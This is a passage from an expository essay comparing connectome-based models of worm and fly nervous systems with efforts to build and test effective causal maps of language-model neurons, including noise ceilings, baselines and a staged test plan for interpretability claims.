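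Pospisil and colleagues use the wiring more loosely. They first estimate each weight from the number and type of synapses, then revise that estimate using the data. Enough data will correct the estimate where the diagram is wrong about a connection. In a simulation of 121,327 fly neurons, this method cut the error at least tenfold compared with using the laser data alone. But the gain depends on how well synapse counts predict real effects, and the simulation's true weights came from a distorted copy of the same diagram. The poor match between raw wiring and the worm atlas suggests that the gain would be smaller in a living animal.

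A wiring diagram also leaves the properties of the neurons unknown. Suppose X drives Y and Y drives Z, with one synapse at each step. If Y multiplies its input by 4 and Z by 1, Z has the same activity as if Y multiplied by 1 and Z by 4. A model fitted only to X and Z can't distinguish these cases and may predict Y badly. Recording Y as well determines both multipliers.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general case using artificial networks. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of some of the neurons in a "teacher" network, which stood in for a brain. The student had the same wiring as the teacher, but its neuron properties were unknown. A related preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that wiring alone often does not determine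 the activity, even when the network's task is known. Recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

The number of neurons the experimenter has to record depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons the network has. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first. Without the wiring diagram, the student networks could not predict the unrecorded neurons. These results concern only activity the network produces by itself, so a student that matches this activity might still respond wrongly to a perturbation that pushes the network into new patterns.

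Wiring is most informative when it is sparse, because each missing connection leaves one less weight to fit. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* tested this on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers treated each network's wiring as known and its weights as unknown, then trained a new network with the same wiring on the same task. When the wiring was sparse, the new network accurately predicted the activity of single neurons in the original. This method would work poorly on a standard transformer. Every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small takes input from all 768 numbers in the residual stream, so knowing only which parts connect would rule out very few weights.

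### When the weights are already known

Boyden and Körding hope that each function measured in the worm will work like a node of an artificial neural network. In an artificial network such as a transformer, the nodes are already defined and the exact weights are stored in a file, so nobody has to infer them from the wiring. Running the network also simulates it exactly.

One could object that this leaves nothing to fit, since any fitted approximation can only be less accurate than the network itself.

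The objection is correct for local functions and for any question about a particular set of texts. An engineer who wants to know whether ablating a neuron changes the answers to 500 given prompts should ablate it and run the prompts. That takes half a second at 1,000 forward passes a second, and no map could give a better answer.

Having the weights isn't enough to answer every question about a network. A single run gives the effect of one perturbation on one text, but questions such as which texts make a neuron important, or whether its effect ever changes sign, also concern texts that nobody has run. Answering them requires a rule that is much shorter than a list of results and correctly predicts new ones. If such a rule exists, it is implicit in the weights.

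The three-part network from the first section is simple enough to show what the rule would look like. There B = max(0, 2A + s) and C = A − B. The effect on C of raising A from 1 to 2 is

- +1 if s is −4 or less,
- −3 − s if s is between −4 and −2,
- −1 if s is −2 or more.

These three lines are a complete effective map for that perturbation, and anyone can use them without running the network. They also show that only s matters. In this example, we can derive the lines from the equations by hand. In a language model, s might depend on the activity of tens of thousands of other units, each of which depends on the text in its own way. Simplifying the equations is then unrealistic, and fitting a rule to experiments becomes a reasonable alternative.

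The fitting equation from the worm proposal also applies here, with y as the effect of perturbing a unit and x as a short description of the text. For a neuron involved in making verbs agree with their subjects, the description might include whether the subject is plural, how far away the verb is, and whether another noun stands between them. The "noise" is everything the description leaves out. Repeating an experiment on the same text gives the same result every time, so only a better description can reduce this noise.

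Such a fit takes little compute. With a description of 20 terms and 2,000 randomly chosen texts, the error from misjudged weights is 1 per cent of the unexplained variance, by the formula σ²K/L. This takes about 2 seconds for one neuron, plus one ordinary run of each text, and 5.8 days for all 250,880 neurons in the model considered earlier. The gradient shortcut would produce estimates for all of them in about 8 seconds, with the errors described earlier.

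The harder problem is that a short map may not exist, because a network might have so many exceptions that no summary much smaller than the weights would predict it well. The evidence so far is encouraging for narrow tasks. Arora and colleagues kept nearly all of a model's preference for the right verb with about 200 neurons, and the Sudoku neurons follow a rule that fits in one sentence. The evidence is weaker for broader tasks. When Munigety reworded the prompts about gifts, the average effect of removing a name feature fell by half. No one seems to have produced a short effective map of an entire language model.

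### Texts as states

In one respect, a language model's state is much easier to control than a worm's. The weights don't change while the model runs, so the text determines the activity of every unit, with no hidden factor such as hunger. An experimenter can put the model into a given state by supplying the text, and return to it as often as necessary by supplying the same text again.

Fitting these functions is difficult because there are so many states. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run through the model.

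The worm is more manageable than a count of its possible neural states suggests, because it seems to use very few of them. If each of its 302 neurons could only be on or off, they would have about 10⁹¹ combinations, but Haspel and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of dimensions, or a limited set of poses, can describe the worm's behaviour. They plan to sample important states, such as roaming and dwelling, more densely than the rest of its repertoire. They also leave out learning and anything else that takes longer than a recording of a few minutes. If ten states covered most of what remained, and each needed its own set of weights, the programme would need 2,500 hours of recording, which is long but possible.

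There is no comparable list of states for a language model, because people can write texts unlike any that an experimenter has tested. A text can also contain instructions that change how the model treats everything after them. If a prompt begins with a request to give only wrong answers, a neuron that normally supports the right answer may have a different effect, or none. The same words later in the prompt would then belong to a different state. These states may also fall into a manageable number of kinds, but experiments on tasks that researchers selected can't establish that.

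Random sampling can still miss rare texts in which a neuron's effect changes sign. If the effect has the same sign in all 2,000 sampled texts, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that the sign differs in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of texts from the same source. A widely used model may process a billion texts, so up to about 1.5 million could be exceptions. The bound does not apply to texts from a different source, such as users' computer code when the experimenter sampled news articles.

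Anyone who makes such a map should therefore state which texts it covers, in enough detail that someone else could draw a new sample from the same range. "Short English sentences with one subject and one verb in the present tense" is a usable range. The experimenter can deliberately include rare constructions from that range, such as long gaps between subject and verb. The map should not be used to make predictions for texts outside the range, just as a worm map fitted to well-fed animals should not be used for starved ones.

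## Testing whether the fitted map predicts behaviour

Once a map has a stated range, an experimenter can test it by predicting the results of experiments that were not used to fit it. If the fitting data include 19 stimulations of AVER, predicting AVAR's response to the twentieth takes little more than averaging the earlier responses. It is much harder to predict whether a hungry worm will reverse when three neurons are stimulated at once, because the map has to be right about nearly everything.

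### Six tests in order of difficulty

Each test needs a baseline, which is a simple prediction the map has to beat, and a noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect map would get. The ceiling is usually below 100 per cent because repeated measurements differ.

| Test | Baseline to beat | Where the ceiling comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New trials of a known perturbation | The mean response over all perturbations | Repeated trials |
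| Held-out perturbations | The mean response, or a prediction from wiring alone | Repeats of the held-out perturbation |
| New combinations | The sum of the single effects (a linear model) | Repeats of the combination |
| New states or inputs | The average effect in the states already tested | Repeats in the new state |
| New individuals or runs | The average of the individuals in the fitting data | Repeats in the new individual |
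| Behaviour | The commonest behaviour, or whatever the animal was doing a moment earlier | A second group of real animals |

A weak baseline can make a useless map look good. Only about 6 per cent of the measured pairs in the atlas count as connected, so a map with no connections would match the atlas on the other 94 per cent.

An experimenter can also easily hold out too little. The left and right neurons in a matched pair in the worm usually have similar wiring, gene expression and activity. If the fitting data include perturbations of the left AVJ neuron, perturbing the right one is hardly a new test, so the experimenter should hold out both. Near-duplicate neurons in a language model cause the same problem.

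The noise ceiling follows from a short formula. If the true effects vary from pair to pair with variance S, and each trial adds noise with variance σ², the best R² that a perfect map can expect against an average of n trials is

S / (S + σ²/n)

With S = 1 and σ² = 4, the ceiling is 0.2 for single trials, 0.5 for averages of four and 0.8 for averages of sixteen. A map with an R² of 0.4 against averages of four trials therefore explains 80 per cent of the variance that any map could explain. But the noise includes variation from uncontrolled states such as hunger, so feeding all the worms may raise the ceiling. A map that was close to the old ceiling may then be far below the new one.

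Repeating a trial on the same text tests nothing in a language model, so each new trial needs a new text of the same kind. The ceiling is still below 100 per cent because the map's description of each text is incomplete.

### How far the worm work has got

The linear model that Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted has passed a test on new animals, and the atlas has passed a looser test on new animals in a new state. Randi and colleagues recorded worms without the light-sensitive protein, using imaging light seven times as bright as before. The brighter light brought on slow waves of activity across the head. To predict which neurons' activity would rise and fall together, they simulated activating one neuron, used the average kernels to calculate how every other neuron would respond, and computed the correlation between each pair of responses. They repeated the simulation with other neurons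 activated and averaged the correlations.

The kernels predicted better than the wiring, as described earlier, and the gap grew much larger when the group drove only six chosen neurons. It would be stricter to choose the six using data from some worms and score the predictions on data from others.

Even a perfect score would fall well short of predicting behaviour. Correlations don't show which neuron drives which, or when either will become active. Two worms could have identical correlations even if one reversed every ten seconds and the other every minute. The worms in this experiment also couldn't crawl, and nobody perturbed them.

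Two later models come closer to modelling movement. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) simulated 15 neurons that help control crawling. Five promote forward movement, eight promote reversal, and two connect to both groups. Morrison and Young took the possible connections from the wiring diagram and estimated synapse strengths from 22 whole-brain recordings. They fed the model the recorded activity of the 112 neurons that supply input to these 15, rather than simulating those neurons.

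The simulated neurons switch between forward and reverse patterns much as the real ones do, staying in each for an average of 12 to 20 seconds. Morrison and Young tuned the model's timescale to match the real speed of switching, which weakens this evidence. In a living worm, many of the 112 input neurons also receive signals back from the 15, so their recorded activity may already indicate which way the worm was going. A good baseline would be a regression that predicts direction from the 112 inputs alone, without modelling the 15.

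The model did less well on perturbations. Morrison and Young stimulated each of the 15 neurons in the simulation and compared the responses with the atlas. Excitation within each group was stronger and more uniform than in the atlas. In the simulation, stimulating a forward neuron always inhibited the reversal neurons, but in the atlas it excited some and inhibited others. Morrison and Young suggest that signals in real worms also travel through neurons outside the 15. The worms' state may matter too, since the model's data came from freely moving worms and the atlas's data came from paralysed ones.

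Simulated ablations and stimuli also gave mixed results. Disconnecting the AIB neurons lengthened forward runs but did not make reversals less frequent, whereas in living worms it does both. Imitating a heat shock made the simulation reverse more often, but only while the stimulus lasted. Real worms go on reversing more often for some time afterwards.

Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, predict the worm's movement. They describe its posture with four numbers and its behaviour as one of four states: forward, reverse, and a turn to each side. They tested the model on two minutes of held-out recordings from 12 neurons, using it to infer the sequence of states and generate the worm's postures. Both broadly matched the worm's actual behaviour, although they had fitted the model to less than ten minutes of data.

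The model predicts behaviour from the neurons' activity, but it does not predict the effect of a perturbation. It could work equally well if some of those neurons reflected movement without causing it. It also leaves out the effects of neurons on one another. Cohen and Dunkel calculated patterns of activity that should steer a worm along the outlines of letters, but so far only a simulated worm has followed them. Using light to impose these patterns on a living worm would be a much better test, because activating a neuron that only reflects movement would not steer the worm.

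### A cohort of simulated worms

None of these models comes close to the cohort of simulated worms that Haspel and colleagues call for, which should respond to any kind of stimulation as real worms would. The simulated worms should crawl in both directions, change speed, steer, turn, stop, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and the males should mate. Their behaviour should vary about as much as real worms' behaviour does.

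Testing a cohort means comparing distributions as well as averages. Suppose a flash of light makes 70 per cent of real worms reverse. In one simulated cohort, every worm has a 70 per cent chance of reversing at each flash. In another, 70 per cent of the worms always reverse and the rest never do. The experimenter has to test each worm more than once to distinguish the two cohorts. With two flashes, 49 per cent of the first cohort reverse both times, compared with 70 per cent of the second.

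Comparing two real cohorts gives the noise ceiling, and a simulated cohort should differ from a real one by no more than that. If 70 per cent of worms reverse on average, two real cohorts of 100 will differ by up to about 13 percentage points in 95 per cent of comparisons, and two cohorts of 1,000 by up to about 4 points. Small cohorts make the test easier to pass, so a pass means little without the number of worms. Nobody can test every kind of stimulation, so the experimenter has to draw a random sample from a stated range.

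### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A simulation that passes the behaviour test may still fail all the others. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues built their "digital sphinx", the walking simulation from the first section, to demonstrate this. One reviewer describes it as a response to Eon Systems, a company that claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain.

The sphinx's brain is a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The group set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and its sign from the transmitter the sending neuron releases. The body is an existing physics simulation of a fruit fly, with 148 sensors for the angles and motion of its legs and body, and 42 actuators that move its six legs.

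The group connected the fly's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a signal about a leg could reach a neuron that normally detects chemicals. They trained only the decoder, the artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and left the worm's wiring and the sensory connections fixed. They trained the decoder with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. The score depended on how closely the simulated legs followed recordings of real flies.

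The sphinx walked with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination. The worm neurons were active in regular cycles, but only because the stepping legs sent them a cyclic signal. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues conclude that the worm's wiring served only as a source of varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

A trained decoder can make a wrong brain model produce the right behaviour. Suppose the right behaviour is x, and three candidate brain models turn x into 2x, 5x and −x. Training gives them decoders that multiply by 0.5, 0.2 and −1, so all three produce exactly x, and we can't tell from behaviour which model is right. But if the experimenter adds 1 to each model's output before it reaches the decoder, the behaviour changes by 0.5, 0.2 and −1. Comparing these changes with the effect of the same perturbation in the animal would rule out at least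 two of the three models.

eLife published the paper with three reviews, and its editors call the evidence for the basic claim solid but ask for more analysis. The most serious gap is that the group did not run the comparison that their conclusion about random networks depends on. One reviewer asks them to shuffle the worm's wiring, or replace it with a random network or another simple system, and see whether the sphinx still walks. Until someone does this, the claim that the worm's wiring made no difference is plausible but unproven.

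Two reviewers suspect that the worm's wiring did make some difference. Crawling in worms and walking in flies are both rhythmic, so the wiring may be well suited to producing the rhythm that walking needs. One of them expects the wiring to be harder to adapt to other behaviours, such as visual navigation. The same reviewer asks how the group would have recognised a bad model if they had not made it absurd on purpose.

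The earlier tests in the order answer that question well. An experimenter can silence a neuron in both the model and the animal, and check whether the behaviour changes in the same way. This comparison is impossible for the sphinx because the worm's neurons have no counterparts in a fly, but it would be possible for a fly's wiring in a fly's body. The reviewers' doubts weaken the claim that the wiring was irrelevant. Walking still isn't evidence that the parts are right, though, because the sphinx walked with sensory connections that the group had chosen at random.

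### Predicting when a language model will be right

Research on language models has concentrated on testing with new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a map needs this test. Suppose every doctor in the texts used for fitting is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent either "doctor" or "male", and more texts of the same kind won't show which, although a text about a female doctor would. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that the inputs are new. The researchers find their interventions using real nouns, then add invented nouns such as "wug" to the model and try the same interventions on them.

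*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether causal knowledge helps prediction. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after an irrelevant change to the prompt. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. To find where the residual stream holds each result, the researchers looked for a subspace where copying the activity from one prompt into another changes the answer as a change in that result would.

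To score a new prompt, they copy its activity in that subspace into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the altered runs consistently give the answer that the copied result implies, the model has probably computed that result correctly. They call this counterfactual simulation. The baselines are the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer) and a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the activity at the last token. The table gives the chance that each method scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the better of the variants they tried.

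| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, usual prompts | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Gift recipient, usual prompts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Gift recipient, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Following an instruction, usual prompts | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

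The probe is best on the usual price prompts, but changing the currency sign removes most of its advantage over guessing. Counterfactual simulation loses much less and came first in eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tried. It works best when researchers already know roughly how the model does the task, and it did not beat confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It also predicts only whether the answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give.

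*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) later found a smaller and less consistent advantage. Two models wrote programs and then judged whether those programs were correct. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right, training on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and testing on programs in another.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe restricted to a causally tested subspace of six dimensions scored 0.73 in the new language, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the full activity and 0.64 for the model's confidence. Random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain depended on which subspace was chosen. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, no causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. Campos and colleagues also trained on one set of Qwen's programming problems and tested on a set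 of a different kind. In one direction of this transfer, every trained method scored slightly below 0.5.

Their results also show that a subspace can control an output without predicting whether it will be right. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the subspace between two prompts changed the verdict as intended more than 90 per cent of the time, but the same subspace predicted whether a verdict was correct no better than a random subspace did. This makes sense because a subspace that carries the verdict may carry a wrong verdict as strongly as a right one.

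A variable can also be easy to read from a model but hard to use to correct the model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026), probes distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 0.98, but even the most successful intervention tested corrected only a minority of the model's errors.

The model's own output is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model whose answers were useless because it said "yes" to every question. But its logit for "yes" exceeded its logit for "no" by a wider margin when "yes" was correct, and moving the threshold on that margin raised accuracy to 81 per cent. To show that an internal map reveals more than the output, researchers should compare it with this logit difference, including a fitted threshold, and not just with the final answer.

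*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on a harder version of the problem. Competitors are given an olympiad problem that a model solves correctly and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In the organisers' first trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal activity was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on its confidence 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both figures come from a small sample, but they suggest that a simple internal probe is far from able to predict a model's success at hard reasoning.

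### A test plan for one model

Suppose an experimenter has taken the model from earlier sections, which has 250,880 MLP neurons, and mapped how its 251 highest-ranked neurons affect verb agreement in short English sentences. For each neuron, a rule with 20 terms predicts how much a perturbation will change the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. The terms describe the sentence and the strength of the perturbation. The experimenter fitted the rules to data from 2,000 sentences, moving each neuron's activity a quarter of the way to its mean and then all the way.

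The experimenter should write down the map's predictions before running any of these tests:

| Test | What to hold out | Baseline | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trials | 500 sentences with new nouns and verbs | The neuron's mean effect | The map's squared error is no lower |
| Held-out perturbations | Moving each activity halfway to its mean | Half the predicted effect of full ablation | The map's squared error is no lower |
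| New combinations | 1,000 random sets of ten neurons, ablated together | The sum of the ten predicted single effects | Interaction terms do not reduce the error, or the map has none and the sum is inaccurate |
| New inputs | 500 sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is", with all such sentences kept out of the fitting data | The neuron's mean effect in the fitting data | The error is no lower, or the sign is wrong for over 10 per cent of effects above 0.1 logits |
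| New run | A fine-tuned copy of the model | The neuron's mean effect in the original | The map's squared error is no lower |
| Behaviour | Which sentences the model gets wrong after ablation of the top 50 neurons | The intact model's logit difference | The map identifies the errors no better |

The 10 per cent and 0.1-logit limits are judgements, and another experimenter might choose different ones, but it is important to fix them in advance. The behaviour baseline is hard to beat, because when the right verb leads by only 0.3 logits, the model is likely to get the verb wrong whichever neurons the experimenter ablates. Passing the test on a fine-tuned copy would not justify using the map on a model trained from a different seed.

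To find the ceiling on R², the experimenter can write the 500 sentences for the first test as 50 groups of ten, giving every sentence in a group the same description. The map then makes the same prediction for all ten, so it can't explain any variation within a group. If a neuron's effects have a variance of 0.04 overall and 0.01 within groups, the best possible R² is 0.75. To check that the map's lead over the baseline isn't due to chance, the experimenter can resample whole groups at random and see whether the map still predicts better than the baseline in at least 95 per cent of the resamples.

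The experimenter should also check the ranking by ablating 1,000 of the other 250,629 neurons, chosen at random, on the same 500 sentences. If more than a few have effects as large as those of neurons in the map, the map is incomplete.

Fitting the map and running all the tests takes about 44 minutes at 1,000 forward passes a second, so computing time is no reason to skip the harder tests. If a map passes the first two tests but fails the third, it can still predict the effects of single perturbations on sentences of this kind, but it is not a reliable basis for deciding which neurons to remove together.
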